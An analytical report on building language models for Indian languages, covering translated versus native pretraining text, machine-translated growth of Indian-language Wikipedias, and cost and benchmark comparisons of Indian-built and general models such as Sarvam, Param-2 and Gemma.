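The first 10 billion tokens account for about 60% of the total MILU gain in both Punjabi and Malayalam. In maths, they account for 88% of the gain in Punjabi and 79% in Malayalam. This fits the earlier evidence that skills carry over from a modest amount of text while facts have to be learned one by one. A developer who mainly wants better reasoning in a language can probably stop training sooner than one who wants broader knowledge.

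But comparing against web-only runs may exaggerate the value of those first 10 billion tokens. By its own count, Sangraha has about 1.2 billion tokens of Punjabi web text, scans and transcripts, and 3.3 billion of Malayalam. If the web-only runs used these, filling 45 billion tokens would have taken roughly 37 passes through the Punjabi text and 14 through the Malayalam. (The experiment used a different tokenizer, so the real numbers would differ somewhat.) Repeated text has lost most of its training value by 37 passes. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the added text being new, and new native text could have helped as much or more. The heavier repetition of Punjabi text would also explain why Punjabi gained more than Malayalam.

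### Does a model learn natural language from translations?

The best evidence on an Indian language outside these projects comes from Tamil. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained small Tamil and Indonesian models on native text, on text translated from English, or on translated text followed by native text. The scores below are for their largest models, which have 774 million parameters. In the grammar tests, the model has to choose the correct sentence from two, so guessing gets 50.

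| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Tamil opinions (positive or negative) | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Indonesian toxic language | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

Models trained only on translated text learned grammar poorly, but further training on native text corrected much of this. In Tamil, the model trained on 4.8 billion translated tokens and then 2.5 billion native tokens did better than the one trained on 5 billion native tokens alone, though its training was also longer. The combined Indonesian model had less than a quarter of the native text, which may be why it didn't catch up with the native-only model.

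The results for opinions favour translation because Velasco and Roque trained all the models for that task on translated reviews. Toxic language depends more on slang and on what a community finds insulting, and even the combined model stayed well behind on that task. Velasco and Roque also found that simplifying the English before translating it made the models worse at predicting native text, probably because it removed variety in words and sentence structure.

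A much larger European project found a similar split. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English into 36 languages. In tests covering five of them, models trained on the translations needed 72% fewer tokens to match models trained on native web text. But the models trained on native text were better throughout on Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the Norwegian public broadcaster. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the overall gain could come entirely from the quality of the English documents.

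Their work also shows that a developer can easily overlook unnatural language. In Swedish, three translation methods of different quality produced models with almost identical multiple-choice scores. When a language model was used to judge the fluency of the models' writing, it ranked those trained on better translations higher, and its comparisons showed no disadvantage for translated text against native text. But human judges more often preferred the model trained on native text in five of the six languages with at least 20 human comparisons, although the samples were small.

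A small amount of better text may fix some of these faults. *Improving Language Models Trained on Translated Data with Continual Pre-Training* (2024) describes small Arabic models trained on 2.2 million translated children's stories. The models had problems with language and cultural bias. Further training on good stories that a stronger model wrote directly in Arabic reduced these problems, and the new stories amounted to 1% of the original training data. However, GPT-4 judged the results, and simple stories are easier to fix than a corpus covering law and medicine.

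### Where local knowledge could come from

Translation can't add a fact that the English source lacks. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat acknowledge this limitation of NPI-v1, and they plan to generate text from Indian school curricula and other Indian documents. The 1.3-point gain on MILU is consistent with this limitation, because Indian exams also include many questions on physics and general history, which English sources cover. A fairer test of local knowledge would score questions about Indian festivals, schemes and places separately.

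The limit comes from the choice of documents as much as from translation. Instead of American web pages, a developer could translate Sangraha's English text from Indian sources into Odia or Maithili, which would carry over knowledge that is probably scarce in Nemotron-CC. A developer could also translate a Hindi article on a government scheme into Maithili, a related language with the same script. The experiments on NPI-v1 tested neither option.

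Generated text has the same limit as translated text. A model that writes a Tamil story about a temple festival without a source can only combine what it has already learned. Given an accurate local document, it can produce several useful versions, such as a lesson, a dialogue and a set of questions. Manoj and colleagues use search results as sources in this way, but they generated too little text to judge its effect.

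### Deciding how much to make and mix

There is no established recipe. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that studies differ so widely in what they translate and how they mix it that general rules are hard to draw. The amount of native text is still a sensible place to start. Since a few passes through the same text cost almost nothing, a developer could allow four passes and fill the rest of the budget with translations:

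translated text needed = Indian-language budget − 4 × native text available

The table applies this to a budget of 45 billion tokens in one language, using Sangraha's counts of native text. A developer with access to other corpora should substitute the larger totals.

| Language | Native text (billions of tokens) | Four passes (billions) | Room for translated text (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 25.0 | 100 | 0 |
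| Malayalam | 3.3 | 13 | 32 |
| Punjabi | 1.2 | 5 | 40 |
| Assamese | 0.3 | 1 | 44 |
| Dogri | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 45 |

Hindi has enough native text to train on without translation, but it may need translated text in chemistry and mathematics, so the choice of subjects matters more than the volume. Malayalam and Punjabi have enough native text to counter some of the patterns the translator introduces. Dogri has so little that its native text would have almost no influence when mixed with translations. That text would be more useful for testing the translator, and it would be wiser to train on less Dogri text until speakers have approved a sample of the translations.

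Developers can repeat translated text during training, so they don't have to produce enough to fill all the room for it. In Malayalam, three passes through 10 billion tokens would nearly fill the space, and the pool-size runs suggest that this would bring much of the benefit. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's translation process used 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens, so translating 10 billion would take about 3,350 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $6,700 per language, excluding the cost of scoring and rewriting. A developer can afford to make this much, train on it and measure the result before producing more.

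The order of training probably also matters. Two teams, Doshi and colleagues and Velasco and Roque, got better results by finishing with native text. But both teams used small models, and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat mixed native text with translated or generated text throughout training. A developer with a large model should therefore try both finishing with native text and mixing throughout, keeping the total amount of each kind of text the same.

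The developer can decide whether to make more translated text by comparing a run using 10 billion translated tokens with one using 20 billion, repeating each run at least once to see how much scores vary by chance. Translated maths and science tests will show whether the model is gaining knowledge from the translated text. The comparison also needs questions written in India and samples of the model's writing for native speakers to judge. If only the translated test scores improve, the developer should spend the next part of the budget on native text or on translating Indian sources.

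Every synthetic document should be labeled, however much synthetic text is used. Idahl and colleagues warn that openly released translations can end up in the web crawls used to train later translation models. Without labels, someone who later collects Dogri text could mistake 40 billion tokens of machine output for text written by people.

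## Enlarging the Indian-language Wikipedias

People can read a new article on an Indian-language Wikipedia themselves, and developers will also train models on it, whereas text that a developer translates for training helps people only through a model.

How much an article adds to training depends on the language. Hindi Wikipedia is a tiny fraction of the available Hindi text, but Santali Wikipedia may be larger than everything else a crawler finds in Santali. If its 16,757 articles average just 100 words, they contain about 1.7 million words, twice as many as the Santali part of FineWeb2. A model may therefore learn much of its Santali from Wikipedia, including any mistakes in the articles.

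### Writing, translating and drafting

Volunteers can write about subjects that no other edition covers, but few people volunteer. Urdu Wikipedia has about 320 contributors a month. Contests and exchanges add some articles. One exchange between Urdu and Ukrainian editors attracted four people on the Urdu side and produced 44 articles.

Translating an article is faster than writing one from scratch. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, introduced Content Translation, which displays the original article next to a machine translation for an editor to correct before publishing. It also carries over links, formatting and citations. *The AI Democratization Paradox* (Zhu and Walker, 2026) reports that editors had used it to create more than two million articles by late 2024. Jonathan Zimmermann founded the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays people to translate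 articles with AI. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), he argues that translating often has more impact than writing new articles, because the sources and structure already exist.

Software can also draft articles without an editor. Lsjbot, the program that wrote most of Cebuano Wikipedia, fills in sentences such as "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family" from a database (RNZ, 2025). *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that software wrote over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions.

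A templated page may be useful to a reader who looks up a beetle or a village, but a model gains less from it because the model has already been trained on the same sentence thousands of times. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2026) found repeated templates, placeholder articles and text in the wrong language or script across Wikipedia's editions. Models trained without these pages mostly did as well as or better than models trained on everything, and the improvement was largest for the lower-quality editions. An edition can therefore double its article count without becoming better training data.

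### Abstract Wikipedia

With Abstract Wikipedia, editors would record an article's content once in a language-independent form instead of translating the article repeatedly. Programs called renderers would turn that content into sentences in each language. An entry might record that the Mahanadi is a river and that it flows through Odisha. The Hindi renderer would have to use a feminine verb form to agree with the word for "river", and the Odia renderer would apply Odia grammar to the same entry. A correction to the entry would reach every language at once, and an Odia editor's entry on a local festival could also appear in English or Tamil.

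Each language needs its own renderer, though, and someone has to program its grammar. The languages with the fewest editors are the least likely to have someone who can. The articles will probably also be plain, since they can use only the kinds of sentence the renderers support.

Abstract Wikipedia is at an early stage. Wikimedia opened its site on March 19, 2026, and it had 1,000 pages by April 10. That month, the developers' task list, Wikimedia Phabricator, still had an open task to encourage volunteers to add renderers in more languages. In July, a contributor wrote on the *Project chat* forum of Wikifunctions, the companion project that hosts the code, that the developers planned to connect Abstract Wikipedia to the language editions in the first quarter of the current annual plan. The contributor objected that if it was too early to evaluate the project, it was too early to release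 it. There is no sign yet that Abstract Wikipedia has added articles to any Indian-language edition.

### Moving text from English to Hindi

Many Hindi Wikipedia articles contain little information. In *On the effective transfer of knowledge from English to Hindi Wikipedia*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tried to expand such articles automatically, using a four-step method. They started with 21,340 biographies that exist in both languages and found 17,226 in which the Hindi version had a lower quality score than the English one.

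1. If the English article has Wikipedia's top grade, as 235 did, they use its text directly.
2. For about 100 others, they first add to the English article from a scanned biography in the Internet Archive. One language model picks the most relevant passage, and another removes praise and opinion.
3. Software matches each Hindi section to the English section on the same topic and translates the English with IndicTrans2.
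4. For each sentence already in the Hindi section, it adds up to three translated sentences that are related to it but don't repeat it.

Das and colleagues report an improvement of 65% by automatic evaluation and 62% by human judgement. The automatic score is:

quality = 0.255 × informativeness + 0.654 × readability + 0.557 × understandability

| | Top-grade English source, before | After | Other sources, before | After |
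|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 53.4 | 114.0 | 62.9 | 136.2 |
| Readability | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Understandability | 17.1 | 18.1 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Quality | 26.2 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 48.0 |

Quality rose by 62% in the first group and 67% in the second, an average of about 65%. About 95% of the rise in each group came from "informativeness", which here means the amount of text. Adding sentences to a page would therefore raise the score even if the sentences were false. Das and colleagues also calculated the scores from English translations, which could hide clumsy Hindi.

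In the human evaluation, seven Hindi speakers compared the old and new versions of 35 sections, scoring the new version 1 if it was worse, 2 if there was no change and 3 if it was better. The average scores were about 2.7 for informativeness, 2.5 for readability and 2.3 for coherence. The main text doesn't show how the 62% was calculated from these scores, but the scores suggest that readers usually found the new version more informative and slightly more coherent.

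None of the ratings covered whether the added sentences were true or had a source. Das and colleagues recommend that experts in the language review the text before anyone adds it to Wikipedia.

### What happened when editors got Google Translate

Content Translation originally relied on weaker translation programs. In January 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation added Google Translate for 78 of the 132 language editions in Zhu and Walker's study, and 12 more got it by August 2020. The other 42 didn't, because Google didn't support their languages. This created a natural experiment, since Google's existing list of languages, rather than anything the editors did, decided who got the better tool. Zhu and Walker used the 42 editions and the earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without it:

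effect = translated articles published − translated articles expected without Google Translate

Over the two years after the change, the tool added an average of 71 translated articles per edition per month. In the last six months the average was 119, up from an earlier average of 85.

Quality didn't seem to fall. Editors deleted a smaller share of the translated articles than before, and an automatic score based on features such as length, sections and references rose slightly. Neither measure tests factual accuracy, and a low deletion rate in a small edition may just mean that nobody read the articles. The translated articles did attract readers, settling at 80 to 90 views a month, compared with 10 to 20 for the median Wikipedia article. The original and its translation together had about 1.6 times as many views as the original had before the translation.

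The top 10% of editions by number of editors, readers and existing articles gained three to four times as much as mid-sized editions and over ten times as much as the smallest. Large editions also gained more relative to their size. Differences in the quality of Google's translations didn't explain these gaps, so Zhu and Walker attribute them to resources such as editors who can review drafts. They call the link between community size and gains a correlation and don't claim to have proved that it is causal.

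The share of translations made from English also rose, from 68% to 81%. The tool brought translated articles to more languages, but their topics increasingly came from English Wikipedia. An article on a Bengali poet that exists only in Bengali does not reach other languages this way.

Zhu and Walker warn against relying on their estimates for single languages, so the study isn't reliable evidence of how much Hindi or Bengali gained. Its general pattern suggests that giving every Indian edition the same tool would help Bengali far more than Santali, unless someone also recruits and trains Santali editors. The study ends in 2020, before editors could ask a chatbot for a whole article.

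### Urdu Wikipedia's sudden growth

Urdu Wikipedia took more than two years to grow from 200,000 to 300,000 articles, then less than two months to reach 500,000. The table uses totals from Wikipedia's article on the Urdu edition.

| Date | Articles | New articles a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2024 | 200,000 | – |
| April 19, 2026 | 300,000 | 120 |
| May 12, 2026 | 400,000 | 4,300 |
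| June 12, 2026 | 500,000 | 3,200 |
| June 23, 2026 | 595,408 | 8,700 |
| November 26, 2026 | 726,958 | 840 |

Each of the roughly 320 monthly contributors would have had to write 27 articles a day to match the pace of mid-June, so software must have produced or drafted most of them. There seems to be no public account of who was responsible or how they did it. Wikimedia's list of milestones attributes a similar jump in the Chechen Wikipedia to a bot that was adding thousands of short articles on places in Mexico, but gives no reason for the growth in Urdu.

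The method matters to anyone who uses the text. Template articles are repetitive but usually accurate if their source database is. Machine translations contain more information and probably more mistakes. Wikipedia's page histories could show which method was used, because they record which account created each article. A developer could sample a few hundred of the new articles, group them by account and ask Urdu readers to check them.

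Until someone does this, Urdu's lead over the other Indian languages isn't good evidence that it has more knowledge online. Almost 60% of the Urdu Wikipedia's articles in late November were less than eight months old. The jump in articles could also mislead people who grade languages by the number of Wikipedia pages, as Joshi and colleagues did.

### When poor translations train the next translator

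Suppose an editor publishes a poor machine translation without correcting it. A developer then trains a translation model on the page, treating it as text written by a person. The model learns some of the mistakes, and another editor publishes its output.

A rough calculation shows when this would be serious. Let b be the share of sentences a model would get wrong even if it had trained on clean text, and s the share of its training text that is uncorrected machine translation. If the model repeats the mistakes in proportion to s, the error rate after many rounds approaches:

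b ÷ (1 − s)

With b at 5%, the error rate settles at 5.6% if a tenth of the text is uncorrected, 10% if half is, and 50% if nine tenths is. The loop would hardly affect Hindi, which has plenty of text outside Wikipedia, but it could ruin translation into a language whose online text is mostly unreviewed Wikipedia articles.

The best-known cases of small Wikipedias filled with machine translation come from outside India. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with machine translation. The volunteer who ran the edition asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations.

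The problem also reached English Wikipedia, the edition with the most people to catch mistakes. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors checking OKA's work found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. A draft on a French noble family cited a book page that didn't mention the family. Editors then restricted OKA's translators but didn't ban their translations in general. An OKA translator who gets four warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support is blocked after the next offence.

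All these cases concern the first half of the loop, in which people publish bad translations. None of them shows the second half, in which a translation model becomes worse because it trained on those pages. Doshi and colleagues' experiments make the second half plausible, since their Hindi and Gujarati models did worse when trained on unfiltered translations than when trained on native text.

There is little direct evidence of either half for Indian-language Wikipedias. Zhu and Walker found that translations already made up 15% to 20% of a few small editions, including Punjabi, before Google Translate arrived, but translated articles aren't necessarily bad. No published audit seems to give the share of uncorrected machine translation in any Indian edition. Urdu and Santali would be good editions to audit first, because Urdu grew suddenly and Santali has so little other text.

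### Is a flawed article better than none?

A translated page with awkward grammar can still help someone who reads only Telugu and may have no other explanation of a disease. Publishing the page also gives later editors something to correct, and the readership figures from Zhu and Walker's study suggest that people want translated articles.

This argument is weaker for a translation that nobody has checked. Readers with a phone can already have a browser translate the English page, and they will know that a machine did it. On Wikipedia, the same text looks as if a person wrote or checked it, and it stays there after translation software improves. An unreviewed page is still easier to find with a Telugu search, but it exposes readers to hidden mistakes. These may not matter much in an article about a film, but they can do harm in a medical article.

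The outcome depends on whether someone who reads the language well checks the article against its sources. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a project in which a person read every AI-drafted article before publication and found very few factual errors, but more problems with the Welsh. "Silent films", for instance, often became "quiet films". Many such mistakes recurred across all the articles, so the library could correct them in bulk. It then published a sample for the Welsh Wikipedia community to review.

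Paying translators doesn't guarantee this kind of checking. OKA advertised a job at $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, or two to eight hours and about $5 to $18 per article. Zimmermann told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota and that some of the worst cases came from people who worked unusually fast. OKA has since added a second language model to compare each translation with the original, alongside human review. It may catch an omitted paragraph, but as with the checks on NPI-v1, it may be unreliable in a language it handles badly.

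Editors also need a quick way to remove bad articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. Style alone is poor evidence of AI use, because some people write like chatbots. Under English Wikipedia's newer policy, editors should consider whether the text meets the encyclopaedia's content rules, according to *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026). An Indian-language edition could adopt the same rules, but it would need enough active editors to apply them.

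Articles should therefore be published only as fast as reviewers can check them. If checking an article takes ten minutes, the 8,700 a day that Urdu Wikipedia added in mid-June would have needed about 180 people working full-time. Five volunteers who each spare an hour a day can check 30 a day. They could begin with subjects that readers search for and don't find. The remaining drafts could stay outside the encyclopaedia until someone has read them, labelled so that developers can filter them.

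## Choosing, adapting or building a model

An organisation that serves Indian-language users can use a general multilingual model as it is, add translation in both directions, train an existing model further, or build a new one.

| Choice | What it takes | Cost of training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Real requests to test with, and native speakers to judge the answers | None | Weak answers in small languages |
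| Translation both ways | The same, plus a good translator | None | Lost names, tone and local meaning |
| Continued pretraining | Billions of tokens of text, an open model and experienced engineers | Thousands of dollars or more | Loss of skills the model already had |
| New model | Usually trillions of tokens, a large cluster of GPUs and a research team | Up to $1 million or more | A model weaker than ones available free |

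### Using a general model

Most of the work here is testing a few models on real requests and repeating the test whenever a supplier changes its model. The organisation pays for each token, or for GPUs if it runs an open model itself.

In *Indic LLM Suite*, Khan and Khapra (2024) gave several reasons not to rely on general models. Indian languages needed up to four times as many tokens as English, and the models performed poorly in Odia, Kashmiri and Dogri and missed cultural references even in English. They also made up more facts in Indian languages than in English. GPT-3.5 correctly identified Yercaud, a hill town in Tamil Nadu, when asked in English, but its answers in Hindi and Telugu were badly wrong.

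These objections have weakened for the large languages, where token counts have fallen and the best models score above 90 on knowledge questions translated into Hindi. The objection about small languages still holds. In the sentence-translation test in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, Gemma-4-31B scored 55.5 in Hindi but 21.6 in Santali and 19.5 in Bodo. A general model is therefore a sensible first choice for a service in Hindi or Tamil but a poor one for Bodo.

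### Translating the question and the answer

A service can translate each question into English, have a model answer in English, and translate the answer back. A phone service also needs speech recognition and a synthetic voice. Bodhan AI, a centre at IIT Madras, released open models for all three tasks in September 2026, and its speech recognition covers 27 Indian languages, according to Deccan Chronicle. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) describes a government alternative, Bhashini, which any app can connect to for translation and speech.

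Two translations make the user wait longer, but the main model then processes English, which needs fewer tokens. At GPT-4o's prices, the chat priced earlier cost 7.77 rupees in Santali and 0.57 in English, so translation would save money if it cost less than 7.20 rupees a chat. In Hindi the saving is only 0.32 rupees before translation, which could easily cost more than that.

In Khullar and colleagues' test on health messages, translating romanised messages into English raised both models' scores, but converting them to an Indian script raised them slightly more. The models just had to sort the messages, so the test didn't cover translating answers and is only a partial comparison with direct prompting.

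A rough rule shows when the full round trip is likely to help:

accuracy in English × share of questions that survive both translations > accuracy in the Indian language

The table applies the rule to the IndicQuest v2 scores, from questions about India.

| Model | English | Indian languages | Share that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 65.4 | 61.8 | 94% |
| Sarvam-105B | 59.3 | 51.2 | 86% |
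| Sarvam-30B | 45.8 | 36.6 | 80% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 52.9 | 28.2 | 53% |

If each translation preserves the meaning 95% of the time, about 90% of questions keep their meaning through both. Translation would then help Sarvam-30B and hurt Gemma. The real threshold is probably higher, because the Indian-language questions were machine-translated and translation errors lowered the scores in the third column.

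The case for translation is strongest in small languages, where specialist translation models do much better than general models. Sarvam-Translate, a small model, scored 45.0 in Bodo and 32.0 in Santali on the same sentence test, well above Gemma in both. A score of 32 is still low, so a Santali service would need speakers to check samples of its answers.

Several kinds of meaning can disappear on the way:

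- **Names.** The Hindi word आशा (asha) means "hope", but it is also a woman's name and the usual term for a village health worker. A translator that writes "hope" removes the person from the question.
- **Tone.** Hindi has three words for "you", depending on respect and closeness. English has one, so the translator has to guess on the way back and may address an elderly patient like a child.
- **Insults and praise.** Khan and Khapra point out that an owl suggests wisdom in English, while calling someone an owl in Hindi means that the person is a fool.
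- **Local terms.** A bigha is a measure of land whose size varies by region. If the translator turns it into an acre, the advice on fertiliser will be wrong.

A service can reduce these losses by keeping a list of names and terms that the translator must not change, and by giving the main model the original question alongside the translation.

### Continuing a model's pretraining

A developer who adapts a model usually works in this order:

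1. Choose an open model that already does the job well in English, with a licence that permits changes.
2. Check how many tokens it needs for the Indian language, and extend the vocabulary if the number is high.
3. Mix the Indian-language text with English, code and mathematics like those in the original training, to limit what the model forgets.
4. Train, and test in both languages at intervals.
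5. Tune the result on requests and answers, then compare it with the original model.

Joshi, Gosal and colleagues (2026) followed a similar plan for Nanda, a pair of Hindi models based on Meta's Llama. They extended Llama's vocabulary by 20% with Hindi tokens, which halved the number of tokens per Hindi word. They then trained on 65 billion tokens of Hindi in Devanagari, in Latin letters and mixed with English. They used Llama Pro, a method that protects what the original layers learned by adding new layers and training only those.

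The computing cost is easy to estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²¹ operations. If a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training run takes roughly 6,700 GPU-hours and costs about $13,000. Trial runs, tuning and salaries will probably cost more than the run itself.

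NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested how much of the training mixture should be in Indian languages. They trained Nemotron Nano three times on 200 billion tokens, changing only the share of Indian-language text. They used the same four tests as the NPI-v1 experiments.

| Indian-language share | MILU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 33.5 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
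| 10% (20 billion tokens) | 58.8 | 41.9 | 82.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| 20% (40 billion) | 60.2 | 43.0 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| 30% (60 billion) | 61.1 | 43.8 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 65.6 |

The step from no training to a 10% share accounts for 88% of the total gain, but some of that gain may not come from the Indian-language text. The starting model was near the end of pretraining, in the stage when developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment, and models often improve during that stage anyway. The experiment didn't include a run on 200 billion tokens without Indian-language text, so it can't separate the two effects.

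NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also trained only one model for each share, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. All four test scores rose each time the share increased. Even if the share made no difference, the three models would come out in that order on a single test one time in six. Four tests make a coincidence less likely, but they aren't independent, because they all measure the same three models. A higher share probably helps, but the one-point gain from 20% to 30% is too small to rely on.

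English results were mixed. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared the models with the baseline on twelve measures, including these:

| English test | 10% share | 20% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | +13.4 | +14.3 | +11.7 |
| MATH-500 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| MATH-500, Minerva version | −2.1 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −2.4 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
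| CommonsenseQA | −1.4 | −1.7 | −0.3 |

Six of the twelve measures fell at every share of Indian-language text, although the paper concludes that the training did not measurably harm English. That conclusion may still be right, because the average fall on those six shrank from 1.5 points at a 10% share to 0.9 at 30%. If Indian-language text were crowding out English, the fall should have grown. The two versions of MATH-500 also moved in opposite directions, which suggests that some of these changes come from how the tests were set up and scored. But there was no comparison run without Indian-language text, so it is still possible that the model would have improved more in English without it.

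Even with a 30% share, the adapted model scored 61.1 on MILU, while Gemma-4-26B scored 64.7 without any of this training. Before spending money on adaptation, a developer should check whether a better general model already performs well enough.

Adaptation seems to work particularly well for a narrow task such as translation. Sarvam made Sarvam-Translate by adapting Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. The model has about 4 billion parameters and averaged 45.7 across 19 Indian languages in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's sentence test, while the much larger Gemma-4-31B averaged 41.8. Google benefits from publicising such uses of its models, but the scores come from a separate test.

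### Training a new model

Building a model from scratch means doing every stage, including making the tokenizer. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes three phases of pretraining, the last of which prepared the models for long documents. The company then tuned them on example answers and finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts.

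Many things can go wrong before a model is ready to test. NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for this work, reports that Sarvam's early GPU clusters were unreliable during month-long runs. Expensive processors also sat partly idle while slower machines prepared the text.

The table compares five Indian models. The first three are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Except for Paramanu's, the costs come from the formula above, with the same GPU speed and price. These estimates cover one successful pretraining run and are probably too low, because mixture-of-experts models tend to use GPUs less efficiently.

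| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Indian languages | Pretraining cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | 106 billion (10.3 billion) | 12 trillion | 10 | $1,030,000 | Open weights |
| Sarvam-30B | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | 16 trillion | 10 | $320,000 | Open weights |
| Param-2 | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | 22 trillion | 22 | $440,000 | On AIKosh and Hugging Face |
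| Krutrim | 7 billion (all) | 2 trillion | 10 | $117,000 | Chat app |
| Paramanu, Hindi | 0.37 billion (all) | 66 billion | 1 | Under $1,000 | Open weights, non-commercial |

**Sarvam** trained both models in India on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. It used a lot of machine-generated text and gave "a substantial portion" of the training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but doesn't say how much. Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially, but the company doesn't appear to have released the training data. The tokenizer handles all 22 Scheduled languages, but Sarvam's documentation lists only ten as supported.

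**Param-2.** BharatGen, a government-supported research initiative, lists English, Hindi and 21 other Indian languages for its *Param2-17B-Thinking* model. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat put the model's Indian-language training text at 2.6 trillion tokens, or about 12% of the total, and classify it as native. That is over six times what the MILA project extracted from Common Crawl, so the count may include repeated or generated text. The data isn't public, so outsiders can't check. The model handles only 4,096 tokens at a time, which is too few for many documents.

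**Krutrim.** *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model beat Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 10 of 16 English tasks. After the first round of tuning, Krutrim made up facts in about a third of its answers to factual questions. In response, the team connected it to web search and trained it to answer only from the sources it was given. Madgula reports that Krutrim's business now centres on cloud computing and Kruti, an assistant that can order food and book cabs.

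**Paramanu.** Niyogi and colleagues trained separate models for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, each on a single GPU. The text was mostly news, blogs, literature and Wikipedia, with no code, scientific articles or legal documents. In the paper's own table, the 2-billion-parameter Sarvam model scored slightly higher than Paramanu in Tamil (35.3 against 34.8) and Telugu (34.55 against 34.50), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that Paramanu beats every language model under 3 billion parameters. In Hindi, the tuned Paramanu model scored 40.1, while Nemotron-Hindi, an adapted 4-billion-parameter model, scored 45.3. Paramanu's results are still good for under $1,000 and make it useful for research, but its licence rules out commercial services.

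### Indian-built and general models compared

In Sarvam's own test, a model judge rated the 105B model's answers above those of rival models in 90% of comparisons. The test has only 110 English prompts, which Sarvam translated into all 22 languages. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) gave a less favourable view of the two models' general ability. The 105B model scored 18 on the firm's index, behind GLM-4.5-Air (23) and gpt-oss-120B (33), two open models of similar size. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess rather than decline to answer. The index doesn't test Indian languages, but guessing is also a problem for a user who asks for advice in Marathi.

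In October 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared models directly on Indian languages. This table adds several results to those given earlier. Gemma-4-26B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token, fewer than Sarvam-105B does.

| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam-105B | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English, model judge | **81.5** | 58.7 | 52.5 |
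| Translation into English, model judge | **68.5** | 64.4 | 46.1 |
| Translation from English, overlap with human versions | 47.1 | **49.7** | 48.7 |
| IndiVibe chat, right language and script | **79.7** | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| IndiVibe chat, fluency | 80.1 | **80.3** | 74.4 |
| Arena-Hard chat, language quality (out of 5) | 3.34 | **3.96** | 3.93 |
| Indian exam questions (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | **87.6** | 85.6 |
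| Engineering entrance exam, physics | 66.6 | **90.9** | 87.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 97.2 | **99.7** | 99.2 |

Sarvam's clearest lead is in translation from English, but it disappears when a program scores the same kind of translation by comparing it with human versions. Neither kind of score is fully reliable, so native speakers would have to judge whether the lead is real. IndiVibe measures the same four qualities as Sarvam's own test, and is probably that test. A lead on it may mean that Sarvam designed its model for the way Indians write, or just for the test.

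Both Gemma models did better on knowledge, science and programming. Sarvam-30B and Gnani-evon-30B, the other two Indian-built models, were well behind Gemma-4-31B on almost every measure. The averages may slightly understate Sarvam-105B's performance, since the main tests cover twelve languages and the company supports only ten. The comparison also leaves out Param-2 and Krutrim, and it provides little evidence about the ten smaller Scheduled languages.

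Sarvam has since released a new version, Sarvam-105B-1711. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0). These results come from internal testing. The new version could rank differently against Gemma, so a buyer should test it directly.

### Should India build its own models?

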